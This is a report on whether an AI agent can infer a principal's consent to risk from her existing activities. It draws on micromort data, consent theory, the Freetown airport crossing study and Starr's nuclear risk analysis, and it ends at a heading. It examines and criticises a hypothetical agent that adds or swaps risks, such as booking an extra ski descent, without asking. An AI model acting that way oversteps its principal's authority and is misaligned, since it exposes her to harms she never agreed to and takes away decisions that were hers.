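# Inferring how much risk a person has accepted from what they already do

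## The argument from a person's activities to their consent

People who act for others have to judge how much danger or loss those others are willing to accept. A mountain guide does this for a client, and a broker does it for an investor. An AI agent, a software system that takes actions for someone as well as answering questions, does it for whoever set it the task. The person for whom an agent acts, whether the agent is human or artificial, is called the principal. Principals seldom say how much risk they will take, but an agent can infer their tolerance for risk from what they already do, such as skiing, speculating in shares or putting untested code into service. The agent can also treat that tolerance as permission for a new risk that the agent itself creates.

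Economists distinguish a revealed preference, which is inferred from what a person chose given the options open to them, from a stated preference, which the person reports in words. Consent is different from either kind of preference. Simmons (1979), in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, describes it as giving another person a special right to act where only the consenter is normally free to act.

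Written out, the inference from activity to permission has five lines:

1. The principal chose an activity.
2. The activity carries a certain risk.
3. So the principal accepts that risk.
4. The agent's act carries a comparable risk.
5. So the principal consents to the agent's act.

Lines 1, 2 and 4 are factual claims that someone could look up or estimate. Line 3 is an inference from choice to preference. Line 5 combines two inferences, one from preference to consent and another from consent to one risk to consent to a different risk. A reader can accept any of these inferences without accepting the others.

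People reason this way about themselves without much trouble. A ski tourer writing on the blog of VVSOR, the Dutch statistics and operations research society, asked how many backcountry trips would add up to the risk people already accept in commuter traffic. She was comparing risks that she would run herself, so the comparison raised no question of consent, as it would if someone else made it for her.

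### Measuring the risk

Line 4 needs a unit. The usual one for the risk of sudden death is the micromort, a one-in-a-million chance of dying, which the decision analyst Ronald Howard introduced around 1980. *Mortality in Different Mountain Sports Activities Primarily Practiced in the Winter Season* (Niedermeier, Gatterer and colleagues, 2019) puts a day's downhill skiing in Austria at about 0.77 micromorts and a day's ski touring, where people climb and descend away from the lifts, at about 4.4. *Simple calculations of avalanche risk for backcountry skiing* (Jamieson, Schweizer and Shea, 2009) gives higher estimates for touring. It cites a Swiss figure of one avalanche death per 50,000 days, or 20 micromorts a day, and recalculates the risk as about 14 for two areas near Davos. For comparison, it gives a 1964 figure for a five-hour day of kayaking, which comes to 50 micromorts.

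These figures are averages over everyone who takes part. In the Austrian data, the daily risk for ski tourers was 5.3 micromorts among members of alpine associations and 3.7 among non-members, and the risk of sudden cardiac death rises steeply in older men. An agent that looks up "ski touring" and finds 4.4 micromorts therefore learns less about its principal's own risk than about the average ski tourer's.

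### From choice to preference

A person's choice shows what she prefers only if we know what she believed and what else she could have done. Someone who skis a slope she thinks is safe has not thereby accepted its risk. Niedermeier and colleagues report that members of alpine associations ran about twice the avalanche risk of other tourers, and mention speculation that avalanche training gives people a false sense of security. If that speculation is right, some of the people who seem most willing to take risks have misjudged the danger.

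Line 3 also counts the risk without counting what the person got in return. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson wrote in *Fallacies of risk* (2004), an essay that Judith Curry (2013) excerpted at length in a post of the same title, that strictly speaking people hardly ever accept a risk as such. They accept a package that contains the risk, its benefits and whatever else bears on the decision, and they live with some large risks only because circumstances force them to. A skier who takes on 10 micromorts for a day of good snow would presumably be glad to have the snow without the micromorts.

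The record is still evidence of a person's risk attitude, meaning how much expected gain they will give up to avoid uncertainty. Someone who goes ski touring every weekend in February is probably less put off by 10 micromorts than someone who will not ride a chairlift, and an agent that had to guess should take that difference into account. But the record is too weak to support line 3, and it becomes weaker evidence the more the new risk differs from the old activity.

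### From preference to consent

Even if the agent has guessed correctly that the principal does not mind a risk of this size, the principal still has not agreed to anything. Simmons distinguishes consent as an attitude of approval from consent as an act, and holds that only the act changes anyone's rights. When the skier sets out on her own, she uses a freedom she already has and gives no rights to anyone else.

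Four kinds of consent come up in what follows, and the differences between them matter because arguments slide easily from one to the next.

| Kind | What it rests on | On a ski tour |
|---|---|---|
| Express | Words, or a direct sign such as a raised hand | She tells the agent to book the steeper route |
| Implied | Conduct that shows agreement in its setting | She reads the plan for the steeper route, turns up and follows it |
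| Presumed | The likelihood that she would agree, when she has given no sign | She is out of reach, a storm is coming, and the agent moves her to a lower hut |
| Hypothetical | What she would agree to under conditions that do not hold | "If she had seen the snow report, she would want the steeper route" |

The tort scholar Kenneth Simons complains in *Actual, apparent and hypothetical consent in tort law* that courts use the word "implied" for several different things. He prefers to call consent "inferred" when a person's conduct is good evidence that she is in fact willing. For example, if a magician asks for a volunteer to be shut in a box, a man who raises his hand, walks up to the stage and steps in doesn't need to say yes for others to infer his consent.

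A skier's record differs from a volunteer's raised hand because the volunteer was answering a question. Simmons distinguishes signs of consent from acts that merely "imply" it. An act may suggest that a person would have agreed if asked, or that it would be stupid of her to refuse, but in neither case has she agreed. Simmons was responding to John Locke, who held that merely travelling on a country's highways counts as tacit consent to its government. Simmons replied that travellers do not normally intend to give such consent. An agent that treats a ski trip as consent to risk is making the same kind of inference as Locke.

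Silence can still be real consent. Simmons imagines a chairman who moves next week's board meeting to Tuesday, asks for objections and hears none. The members have tacitly consented by saying and doing nothing. Simmons sets five conditions for such consent, which he first published in a 1976 article and revised for the book. It must be clear that consent is in question, and the person must know it. She must have a definite and reasonably long period in which to object, and know how to do so. She must know when that period ends. Objecting must be reasonably easy. Finally, objecting must not seriously harm her, as it would if the chairman asked dissenters to signal by cutting off an arm.

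Last winter's ski trips meet none of these conditions, because nobody asked the skier a question she could have answered. A message could meet all of them if, at six in the evening, the agent proposed a longer route and told her she could refuse with one word before it booked at nine. If she read the message and didn't refuse by nine, she would have consented, but her silence would not count as consent if her phone was off.

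Some philosophers think Simmons asks too much. Joseph Raz gave the example of a park with a notice at the gate saying that everyone who enters must keep certain rules. Visitors go in to enjoy themselves, with no intention of taking on an obligation. According to *Joseph Raz’s criticisms of Simmons’ definition of consent*, Raz proposed that consent needs only a belief that one's behaviour will change another's normative situation, will do so because of that belief, and will be understood that way by observers. Davis (2017), in *Locke, Simmons, and Consent*, reads Locke's tacit consent as a reasonable presumption of actual consent, which the person can rebut. Both accounts make it easier for conduct to bind a person, but they do little for the agent, because the principal has seen no notice like the one at the park and cannot rebut a presumption she has never heard of.

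The remaining kinds, presumed and hypothetical consent, need no sign from the principal. Simons defends a limited role for presumed consent. If two acquaintances are camping and one falls asleep by a dying fire and begins to shiver, the other may put a sleeping bag over him. But Simons also quotes the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg, who would let one person rely on another's disposition to agree only when the evidence of that disposition is overwhelming, there is no time to ask, and the act averts a serious loss rather than just securing a benefit. A presumption is not enough when it is easy to ask, and an agent planning a holiday can nearly always send a message. Choosing a better descent would also secure a benefit rather than avert a serious loss.

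Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, sets out two general objections to hypothetical consent. The first is that consent is a power, which has no effect unless someone uses it. The second is that hypothetical consent adds nothing to the reasons a person would have for consenting. If a skier would agree to go to the north side because the snow is better there, the better snow is already the reason to go. Enoch thinks both objections can be met in some cases. He distinguishes two things people want from autonomy, which he calls nonalienation and sovereignty. Nonalienation means that their lives fit their own deep commitments, and sovereignty means that they have the final say. On his account, hypothetical consent can serve nonalienation but not sovereignty. An agent that knows its principal well may therefore choose as she would have chosen and still violate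 her sovereignty by making a decision that was hers to make.

MacLean (1982), in *Risk and Consent*, considered central decisions that impose risks on large numbers of people, concluded that actual consent to them was impossible to obtain, and turned to what a reasonable person would agree to. An agent with one principal can ask that principal directly, so this reason for relying on hypothetical consent does not apply.

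### From one risk to another

Even if the agent is right about everything so far, including that the principal has consented to a risk of a certain size, it is still unclear what else she has consented to. Dougherty (2021), in *Consent*, lists as an open question what determines the set of actions that a given consent permits. Line 4 of the argument uses the size of the risk to determine this, but "size" is ambiguous.

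In an invented example, a principal asks an AI agent to plan a day's ski tour on a route she has in mind. The route carries 10 micromorts, which is between the Austrian and Swiss averages. This is her background risk, the risk she already runs through an activity she chose. In one version, the agent finds that the car park is closed and swaps her route for a neighbouring one that also carries 10 micromorts. In another, it notices that she will finish by noon and books a second descent for the afternoon, which carries another 10 micromorts. The second descent is an added risk, one that someone else's act puts on top of the background risk.

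| | Her own plan | What the agent brings in | Her total for the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapping the route | 10 | 10, in place of the original | 10 |
| Adding a descent | 10 | 10, on top of the original | 20 |

(The exact total in the bottom row is 19.9999, because she can only die once.)

The near-doubling holds for real slopes too, as long as the chance of an accident on each is small. Jamieson and colleagues calculate the risk of skiing *n* avalanche-prone spots in a day as [1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ] × *c* × *k*, where *p* is the chance of setting off a potentially fatal avalanche at one spot, *c* is the chance of being caught in it and *k* is the chance of dying if caught. When *p* is below about one in a hundred, the bracketed term is very nearly *n* × *p*, so each further spot adds about as much risk as the one before.

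Line 4 is true in both versions because the agent's act and the principal's planned activity each carry 10 micromorts. In the swap, "comparable" means that the new day is as dangerous as the old one. With the extra descent, it means that the addition is as dangerous as everything the principal had planned, which brings the day to 20 micromorts. Her choice of a 10-micromort day is some evidence that she would accept other 10-micromort days. It may even be evidence that she would not accept a 20-micromort day, because she could have planned two descents and planned only one.

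The additive reading also sets no limit on how much risk the agent can add. If the agent treats 20 micromorts as her accepted level once she has skied the afternoon, it can add another 20 next time, and then 40. Ten doublings take her from 10 micromorts to 10,240, about a one in a hundred chance of death, even though each added risk was "comparable" to what she already did.

A defender of the agent could answer that skiers add risks all the time. Someone who tours on twenty days a winter runs a risk of 200 micromorts over the season, and one more descent adds little to that. The time frame does matter, because whether an act replaces a risk or adds one depends on the period over which the agent counts. Moving a tour from March to February, for example, adds nothing to the season's risk. But the skier chose to go on each of the twenty days herself, and she got a day in the mountains each time.

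Hansson's essay helps to explain why the swap is the better case. He uses the term "sheer size fallacy" for the argument that people should accept Y because they accept X and Y is a smaller risk. In the passage that Curry reproduces, he says that comparing risks can guide a choice directly only if the risks are alternatives in the same decision. Two routes for the same morning meet that condition, but a morning route and an afternoon route don't, because a person can take both.

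Even a swap at equal micromorts can go wrong, because the number leaves out the kind of risk. Avalanches cause most deaths among ski tourers in the Austrian studies, while falls are the main cause of death on steep rock and ice, and a principal may be comfortable with one risk and terrified of the other. It also matters who gains. *The Epistemology of Technological Risk* points out that exposing someone else to a danger to earn oneself a fortune differs from exposing oneself, even when the expected harm is the same. If the agent's maker earns a commission on the neighbouring route, the swap is no longer just an exchange of 10 micromorts for 10.

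### When an agent should ask

An agent that asked about everything would avoid all these difficulties, but it would be useless. Similarly, Simons notes that if doctors and athletes were liable whenever apparent consent turned out not to be real, they might spend too much time checking or give up the activity. But an agent that never asks makes decisions that belong to its principal.

Designers of AI agents have begun to specify when an agent may act without asking the user. *The Privacy Guardian Agent* (2026) proposes an agent that uses a profile of the user's privacy preferences to settle routine requests for consent to data collection. The agent passes uncertain or high-risk cases to the user, who can review and override its decisions. A scoring rubric in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (2025) gives an agent 3 points if its actions had almost no chance of a risky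 outcome, and 0 if, without the user's permission, it took risky actions that were likely to lead to severe harm. The rubric's labels do not account for risks the user already takes elsewhere.

The argument from activities would let an agent treat as routine, and so take without asking, any risk comparable to those the principal already takes. If "comparable" means a risk that replaces one of hers, the agent may rearrange her day within the total risk she chose but must ask before raising that total. If it means an additional risk of similar size, the agent can keep adding risks without ever having to ask.

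## What travellers to Freetown airport revealed by their choice of crossing

Sierra Leone's international airport lies across an estuary from the capital, Freetown. There is no bridge, and the drive round takes hours on bad roads. Between 2005 and 2012 most air travellers crossed by ferry, water taxi, hovercraft or helicopter, and all four had fatal accidents in those years. The economists León and Miguel (2016) used these choices to estimate how much travellers would pay for a safer crossing. Their paper, *Risky Transportation Choices and the Value of a Statistical Life*, appeared in the *American Economic Journal: Applied Economics* in 2017.

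| Crossing | Risk of death per trip (micromorts) | Ticket | Total time (minutes) | Share of trips in the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ferry | 44.3 | $0.50–2 | 100 | 57% |
| Water taxi | 25.5 | $35–40 | 35 | 25% |
| Hovercraft | 38.8 | $35–50 | 28 | 16% |
| Helicopter | 184.1 | $70–80 | 12 | 2% |

León and Miguel calculated the risks by dividing the deaths on each kind of craft by the estimated number of passengers it had carried. Some of the figures are based on very few accidents. The water taxi had only one, which killed five people in February 2009. A second accident with the same death toll would have doubled the rate to 51 micromorts and made the water taxi look more dangerous than the ferry.

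In August and September 2012, interviewers stopped one passenger in four at the landings, and nobody refused to take part. The 561 travellers, 336 of them African, also described earlier crossings, which brought the total to 1,793 trips. Anyone who flies to Sierra Leone has to cross the estuary somehow, so these travellers are less likely to be unusually bold than the workers in studies of dangerous jobs, which may attract people who don't mind danger.

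The statistical model assumes that a traveller weighs three things: the chance of dying, the price of the ticket and the time the crossing takes, which the model values at her hourly wage. In symbols, the worth of a crossing to her is

(1 − *p*) × *v* − (*c* + *w* × *t*) + *ε*,

where *p* is the risk of death, *v* is what a safe arrival is worth to her, *c* is the fare, *w* is her wage, *t* is the time and *ε* covers everything the researchers cannot see. León and Miguel then looked for the trade-off between risk and cost that best fitted the choices people had made. They also allowed for how travellers rated each craft's comfort, noise, crowding, location and clientele.

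### The value of a statistical life

Economists call this trade-off the value of a statistical life. It is the amount of money a person would give up for a small reduction in her risk of death, divided by the size of the reduction. Suppose a traveller could avoid 10 micromorts by paying $20 more, and she declines. Then

$20 ÷ (10 ÷ 1,000,000) = $2,000,000,

and she values a statistical life at no more than $2 million. If she had paid, the figure would have been at least $2 million. The word "statistical" is there because the sum describes a crowd. Among 100,000 people who each face 10 micromorts, one will die on average, and at $20 each they would together pay $2 million to prevent that death. None of them has offered to die for $2 million.

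The same calculation works for the real crossings. A traveller who takes the ferry instead of the water taxi accepts an extra 18.8 micromorts of risk, saves about $38 on the ticket and loses 65 minutes. If her time is worth $10 an hour, she is about $27 better off, so her choice implies that she values a statistical life at no more than about $1.4 million.

Across all the trips, León and Miguel estimated an average value of a statistical life of $577,000 for African travellers and $924,000 for the others, after adjusting for purchasing power. The 95 per cent intervals are wide and overlap, running from about $398,000 to $1.14 million for African travellers and from $685,000 to $1.26 million for the others. The African estimate was only $295,000 before León and Miguel accounted for comfort and the other amenities.

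These figures are rates of exchange between risk and benefit. They don't measure how much risk anyone has agreed to, just as the price of petrol doesn't measure how many litres a driver wants. Two people who both put the value at $2 million may run very different risks over a year, because one finds more things worth doing at that rate.

At $577,000, an extra 10 micromorts is equivalent to losing $5.77 for the average African traveller. If an agent puts her on a more dangerous boat that is no cheaper, faster or more pleasant, it makes her worse off by the standard it inferred from her own choices. The rate holds only for small changes in risk, because someone who would accept one micromort for 58 cents would not accept certain death for a million times as much.

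### Samuelson's idea and its limits

The method goes back to the economist Paul Samuelson, who wanted in 1938 to rid economics of "utility", a quantity nobody could measure. He reasoned that a shopper who buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another reveals that she prefers the first. If she is consistent, she will not later buy the second when she could have the first. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) traces what followed. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker strengthened the consistency condition enough to recover everything that utility theory implied about demand. In 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to construct a utility function from a finite list of choices. Economists now use such functions to predict choices in situations nobody has observed, and financial economists infer an investor's risk aversion from her portfolio in much the same way.

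A traveller's choice shows only how she ranked the options open to her. In October 2008 the hovercraft was out of service and the water taxis had not yet started, which left the ferry and the helicopter. Taking the ferry that month showed that a traveller preferred it to the helicopter, but not whether she would have paid $38 to cut her risk by two-fifths, because that option was unavailable. León and Miguel used these interruptions to learn which craft passengers chose when their usual one was missing. But even the safest crossing available always carried a real risk, and anyone who wanted to avoid that risk altogether had to give up the trip.

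Many ferry passengers may not have known how dangerous the ferry was. When travellers were asked to rank the crossings by risk, 60 per cent ranked the ferry safest, though it was the second most dangerous, and only 7 per cent ranked the water taxi safest. Of those who had chosen the ferry, 84 per cent gave safety as a reason. The model uses the accident record, so it treats these passengers as having accepted extra danger to save money, but many of them thought the ferry was the safest boat as well as the cheapest.

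The model's account of some passengers is hard to believe. Once a traveller's time is worth more than about $35 an hour, the ferry is more expensive than the water taxi when her time is counted, and it is also more dangerous. A traveller who still took it may have liked something else about the ferry, but the simplest explanation is that she thought it was safe.

León and Miguel tested whether ignorance was distorting their results. They found no statistically significant difference between Sierra Leoneans, who had presumably heard more about the accidents, and other Africans. Excluding people's first trips lowered the estimate for the whole sample from $598,000 to $491,000, which they regarded as a small change. They concluded that poor information was not a key driver of the results. But these tests would not detect a mistake that everybody shared, and the belief that the ferry was safest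 looks like one.

Hausman (2000), in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, calls revealed preference an unclear notion and says that economists should abandon it. Köszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, are more hopeful, because people's mistakes tend to follow patterns. They imagine someone who has just seen a fair coin land heads six times and believes that tails is "due". Asked which of two kinds of berry she wants if the next flip is heads and which if it is tails, she chooses blueberries for tails. An observer who knows about her mistake can tell that she prefers blueberries.

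By the same reasoning, a passenger who takes the ferry because she thinks it is the safest boat has revealed that she cares about safety. An agent that knew only her choice would book the ferry again, but if it also knew her reason, it would tell her that the water taxi is safer.

### Pay for dangerous work

Most estimates of the value of a statistical life come from wages. Economists since Adam Smith have reasoned that employers must pay more to fill dangerous jobs. The extra pay per unit of risk gives a rate at which people trade money for risk, as the Freetown fares do.

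In *Safety at Any Price?* (1977), Oi defended this way of thinking. Like Hansson, he held that people take risks for the sake of what comes with them. He argued that they pursue a risky activity until the expected harm from accidents in doing a little more would equal the extra pay or pleasure. Oi granted that people may underestimate small risks, but he thought most of the evidence for this was anecdotal. He cited a Michigan survey in which workers' rankings of dangerous industries came close to the official injury figures.

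A more recent review, Kniesner and Viscusi's *Compensating Differentials for Occupational Health and Safety Risks* (2022), puts the median American estimate at about $10 million, with the middle half running from about $5 million to $15 million. An average private-sector job in the United States carries about 40 micromorts a year, so at $10 million a worker would earn roughly $400 a year for running that risk. Kniesner and Viscusi cite a study in which chemical workers' own estimates of the danger matched the injury rate for their industry. They add that the theory can hold even if some workers don't understand the risk, because the wage depends mostly on the marginal worker, the one an employer only just manages to attract.

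That last point helps someone studying a labour market, but not an agent whose one principal may be among the workers who never understood the risk. Oi raised a related difficulty, that the riskiest jobs probably go to the people who value their own safety least. Their wages are a poor guide to anyone else's preferences.

Other economists doubt that the premium exists for most workers. Dorman and Hagstrom (1998), in *Wage Compensation for Dangerous Work Revisited*, re-examined American household data from 1982 and found that the measured premium changed greatly when they accounted for differences between industries. Their strongest finding was that non-union workers in dangerous jobs probably earned less, not more. The Economic Policy Institute, an American think tank, attributes low pay for dangerous work to employers' power over people with few other job options, and notes that workers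 who quit for their safety can lose their unemployment insurance as well as their wages. If the alternative to a dangerous job is no job, taking it shows only that the worker prefers it to unemployment.

Whether workers earn a premium for dangerous jobs is still disputed. In January 2026 a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, *The myth of wage compensation for hazardous work rears its ugly head*, attacked a newspaper for presenting the premium as established fact, and readers replied that newer and better studies do find one. *Compensating Wage Differentials in Labor Markets* (Lavetti, 2023) describes the estimates as having persistent credibility problems. Probably only some workers are paid for danger. Gelman made a point more relevant to this report when a reader mentioned the large bonuses Russia pays new soldiers. Even if the bonuses do pay for risk, he wrote, there is no reason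 to expect civilians to put the same price on the risk from a pollutant.

The non-African travellers to Freetown airport earned about $48 an hour on average, yet their estimated value of a statistical life was less than a tenth of the median American estimate based on wages. An agent that used its principal's job to infer the rate at which she trades money for risk, then applied that rate to her travel, could be wrong by a factor of ten.

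Poverty distorts the inference further. León and Miguel mention research by Michael Kremer and colleagues on how much further people in rural Kenya would walk to reach cleaner water. The walks implied that families would give up less than $1,000 to avert a child's death from diarrhoea. People with so little money and time cannot give up much for anything, so it would be grotesque to treat the figure as a measure of the risks they accept for their children.

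### Whether asking works better

Weak self-control is another reason to distrust choices. Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, mention people who don't wear seatbelts yet believe that life is priceless. They argue that what people do is not automatically better evidence than what they say, though economists have often trusted it more. Estimates based on dangerous jobs rely on workers with unusual preferences and assume that people can judge small changes in the risk of death, which people do badly.

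As an alternative, they asked people about whole lives. They showed about 3,000 Americans pairs of short biographies that differed in income, age at death, hardship at work and other respects, and asked which life each person would prefer. Nobody had to think about probabilities. Stated preferences like these are also evidence, but they can be noisy. People who saw the same pair again about four weeks later picked the same life only 74 per cent of the time.

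The researchers also gave the pairs to GPT-5.4, a language model from OpenAI. Its choices predicted a respondent's choice better than another respondent's choice did. Telling the model about the person's age, family and attitudes, including attitudes to risk, did not meaningfully improve its predictions. Abdel Haq and colleagues say they cannot establish whether a model can recover a specific individual's preferences, as an agent acting for one person would need to do.

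Using a person's preferences to choose for her also assumes that she ranks the options the same way whoever does the choosing. Köszegi and Rabin point out that economists who see a person pick blueberries over huckleberries conclude that anyone choosing on her behalf should pick blueberries. The assumption is probably safe with fruit, but less safe with a helicopter flight. A traveller might choose the flight herself but resent finding that her assistant had already paid for it.

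León and Miguel used their rate to value a safety improvement, which needs nobody's consent. Sierra Leone was considering a new airport, costing about $312 million, that travellers could reach by road. If the road were only as safe as the water taxi, the average risk would fall by 13.5 micromorts a trip. With 700,000 passengers a year, that would save about 9.5 lives a year, worth $5.5 million at the African travellers' rate. To justify a more dangerous crossing at the same rate, a government would have to give each passenger something worth about $8 for every 13.5 micromorts it added, and it would still have to ask whether they wanted the trade.

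## Nuclear power judged by the risks people already took

In 1969 Chauncey Starr, the dean of engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried to work out how safe a new technology would have to be before Americans accepted it. He looked at the risks they already took instead of asking them. Americans had lived for decades with cars, aeroplanes and power stations, and Starr reasoned that by trial and error they had arrived at a tolerable balance between the benefits of these things and the deaths they caused. If accident records revealed that balance, he could use it to judge newer technologies such as nuclear power.

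His article in *Science* applied revealed preference to a whole country. Readers often took its formulas more seriously than he did. In *Revealed Preferences*, Otway and Cohen (1975) complained that people cited the results without their qualifications and sometimes treated the results as "quasi-laws" of human behaviour.

### How Starr compared risks

Starr explicitly assumed that national accident records were good enough to show consistent patterns of deaths, and that the preferences behind those patterns would last long enough to support predictions.

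For each activity he estimated the risk of death per hour of exposure, because he thought an hourly measure was closer than a yearly one to how people decide whether to do something. He valued the benefit in money. For electricity, he estimated that national product would be smaller without it by about $1,000 a year for each American, or almost a quarter of national product per head. He separated voluntary from involuntary activities and plotted risk against benefit for each group. The involuntary group consisted of motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards.

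Starr drew three conclusions from the plots:

- The public seemed willing to accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times as great as involuntary ones.
- The acceptable risk rose with roughly the third power of the benefit, so an activity worth twice as much could be eight times as dangerous.
- The death rate from disease seemed to serve as a psychological yardstick for other risks. As more and more Americans travelled by car, for example, the risk per hour fell until it was slightly below the risk from disease.

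The factor of 1,000 depends heavily on counting risk by the hour. The ski tourer who runs 200 micromorts over twenty days a winter takes 2 micromorts an hour if each tour lasts five hours. Someone who lives beside a dangerous plant may be exposed for all 8,760 hours of the year, so a thousandth of the skier's hourly risk would give that neighbour about 17.5 micromorts a year. Counted by the year, the skier's voluntary risk is only about eleven times the neighbour's involuntary one.

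Starr knew that the unit used to measure risk mattered. He and his colleague Chris Whipple returned to the subject in a 1980 article, included in Kunreuther's collection of seminar papers, *Risk* (1982). They discussed drivers who don't wear a seat belt because a fatal crash on any one trip is so unlikely. The same drivers might buckle up if they thought about a lifetime of trips.

### The target for nuclear plants

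The geneticist Joshua Lederberg retraced Starr's nuclear calculation in The Washington Post's *Atomic Risk Hard to Rate In Terms of Electrocution* (1970). Starr had counted four deaths a year for every million-kilowatt power station of the conventional kind. He took this figure as the balance that society had struck between the costs and benefits of electricity, and used it to judge nuclear plants. He supposed that a nuclear catastrophe would cause ten fatal cancers for every million people. With a million people exposed,

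10 deaths ÷ 4 deaths a year = 2.5 years,

so a plant that had one catastrophe every two and a half years would be no deadlier than a conventional station. No company would build such a plant, because it would need about thirty years of operation to justify the investment. On these figures, the owners' money demanded a plant twelve times as reliable as public safety did.

Lederberg objected to the cancer estimate. He wrote that nobody knew whether the fallout would cause five cancers or 500, and that the calculation left out harm to unborn children and genetic mutations. With 500 deaths per catastrophe, the same division gives 125 years, and protecting the public requires a far stricter standard than protecting the owners' investment.

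He also objected that people have some control over the risk from ordinary electricity. He paid extra for safe wiring, looked after his appliances and taught his family to be careful, which brought his own risk below average. He would have to move away to escape the nuclear risk, and he was not sure where he could go.

Six days later Starr replied in a letter from UCLA (1970). He wrote that he had described the trade-offs society had made in the past, and had not advocated nuclear power or any standard of social value. He called his analysis approximate and exploratory, and said deaths were only the first of the social costs that a fuller study would count. He had used the nuclear example to show that protecting a large investment can require more safety than the public demands. He dismissed the point about wiring because people use electricity at home the same way whatever kind of plant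 generates it.

Starr was right about the wiring, but his answer raises a problem for his target. According to Lederberg, the four deaths included every death associated in any way with conventional power. If some of those deaths were caused by faulty wiring at home, a nuclear plant would not prevent them. Replacing a coal-fired plant with a nuclear one would prevent only the deaths caused by mining, transporting and burning the coal. To keep total deaths from rising, the nuclear plant could cause no more deaths than it prevented, so its limit would have to be lower than four.

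Later events gave some support to his point about investment. In the collection that Kunreuther edited, the physicist Alvin Weinberg observed that the electricity company and the reactor's manufacturer lost the most from the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. He expected the fear of such losses to make the industry more careful, but he thought government regulation would also always be necessary.

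### The reanalysis

Harry Otway and J. J. Cohen tried to reproduce Starr's curves from his data while working on a joint project of the International Atomic Energy Agency and a research institute near Vienna.

Otway and Cohen began with miners' wages, one of Starr's two sources for the cubic rule. Starr had found that accident rates in mining rose with about the third power of the hourly wage. But miners would earn something even if the work were safe, so the whole wage cannot be payment for danger. When Otway and Cohen subtracted $2.00 an hour, the average pay for basic services in coal mining in 1967, the relationship became essentially a straight line.

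A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose one mine pays $3.00 an hour and another pays $3.50, and the second has about one and a half times as many accidents. The second mine's wage is a sixth higher, and 1.167³ is about 1.6, so accidents appear to rise with the cube of the wage. But the pay above $2.00 rises by half, from $1.00 to $1.50, so accidents also appear to rise in direct proportion to this extra pay.

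Other evidence suggested that something besides danger was setting the wages. Larger coal mines generally paid more than small ones, although the small ones had more accidents. In 1971, other researchers added data from more mining industries and states, and concluded that they could not justify inferring any general relationship.

For the wider range of activities, Otway and Cohen had a computer fit the curves.

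| Data | Power of the benefit in Starr's rule | Power found by Otway and Cohen | What doubling the benefit does to the risk, on their figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mining wages | 3 | About 1, after subtracting basic pay | Doubles it |
| Voluntary activities | 3 | 1.8 | Multiplies it by about 3.5 |
| Involuntary activities | 3 | About 6 | Multiplies it by about 64 |

The involuntary curve was based on only three points. Otway and Cohen left out natural hazards because Starr had assigned them no benefit and had placed them arbitrarily on the graph. They did not present the new exponents as better laws, and they warned that with so few points, moving one would change the curve greatly.

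The new curves also undermined the factor of 1,000. If both kinds of risk rise with the cube of the benefit, the ratio between them is the same at every level of benefit. With exponents of 1.8 and 6, each doubling of the benefit shrinks the ratio about eighteenfold, and the two curves eventually cross. Otway and Cohen still thought that personal control and the chance to avoid a risk were important to whether people accept it, but they considered any specific number speculative.

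The money values were just as uncertain. Otway and Cohen divided the gross product of the electricity, gas and sanitary industries by the population and got a benefit of about $100 a person, compared with Starr's $1,000. They did not say which figure was right. Under the cubic rule, a tenfold difference in benefit changes the acceptable risk by a factor of 1,000, which is as large as the gap Starr had found between voluntary and involuntary risks.

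As for the yardstick of disease, Americans might have started travelling by car more because they could afford to. Participation in car travel rose about sevenfold while disposable income rose about fourfold after inflation. Otway and Cohen concluded that Starr's results were "excessively sensitive" to the assumptions and to how the data were handled, and that simple mathematical laws of this kind were unlikely to exist.

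That conclusion seems right about the exponents. It is more plausible that people accept more risk when they choose it than when others impose it, and that is a problem for anyone who treats a principal's hobbies as evidence of her consent. Starr's nuclear comparison was at least between two involuntary risks. An agent that adds a risk because its principal skis is justifying an imposed risk by a voluntary one. If the factor of 1,000 held, her choice of a 10-micromort ski tour would suggest she might tolerate an imposed risk of about 0.01 micromorts per outing.

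### What people said about the same risks

In 1978, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and two colleagues instead asked people directly about 30 activities and technologies, including skiing, handguns, vaccination and nuclear power. The 76 participants were Oregon members of the League of Women Voters, a public affairs organisation, and their husbands.

Some participants rated how much each item benefited society, and others rated its risk of death. Everyone then said whether the present risk was acceptable and, if not, how many times safer the item should be or riskier it could be. They also rated each risk on nine scales, such as how new it was and how much people dreaded it.

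The participants judged that the risk should be lower about half the time, that it was acceptable 40 per cent of the time, and that it could be higher 10 per cent of the time. Starr's method assumes that society accepts the risks it has come to live with, and these participants disagreed in about half of their judgments.

But the study also gave Starr some support. The levels of risk that participants considered acceptable rose somewhat with perceived benefit, although the present risks bore little relation to it. The correlations between acceptable risk and benefit were 0.31 among people who had rated benefits and 0.42 among those who had rated risks, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Starr and Whipple later cited this result to defend comparing perceived risks with perceived benefits. They also noted that people who had thought about the benefits first were consistently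 willing to accept more risk than those who had thought about the dangers first.

Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the study almost unchanged. In August 2013 they recruited 83 Americans through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, and kept the 75 who had evidently read the instructions. These participants put the 30 risks in much the same order as the original participants had, with a correlation of 0.83, but they were more content with the present risks. In 66 per cent of their judgments the present risk was acceptable, and in only 26 per cent it should be lower. Fox-Glassman and Weber suggest that many of the activities really had become safer, and that the League's members may have had stricter standards.

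The link between benefit and acceptable risk did not reappear. Both correlations were slightly negative, and neither was statistically significant. Some individual answers are puzzling. Participants rated handguns the most dangerous item on the list, yet on average they wanted almost no change in the risk. On average they wanted skiing to be seven to twelve times safer, although they rated it the most voluntary risk. The groups had only 33 and 42 people, too few to rely on the figure for any single activity. An average near "no change" may also hide disagreement between people who want much less risk and people who would allow more.

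### Dread and unfamiliarity

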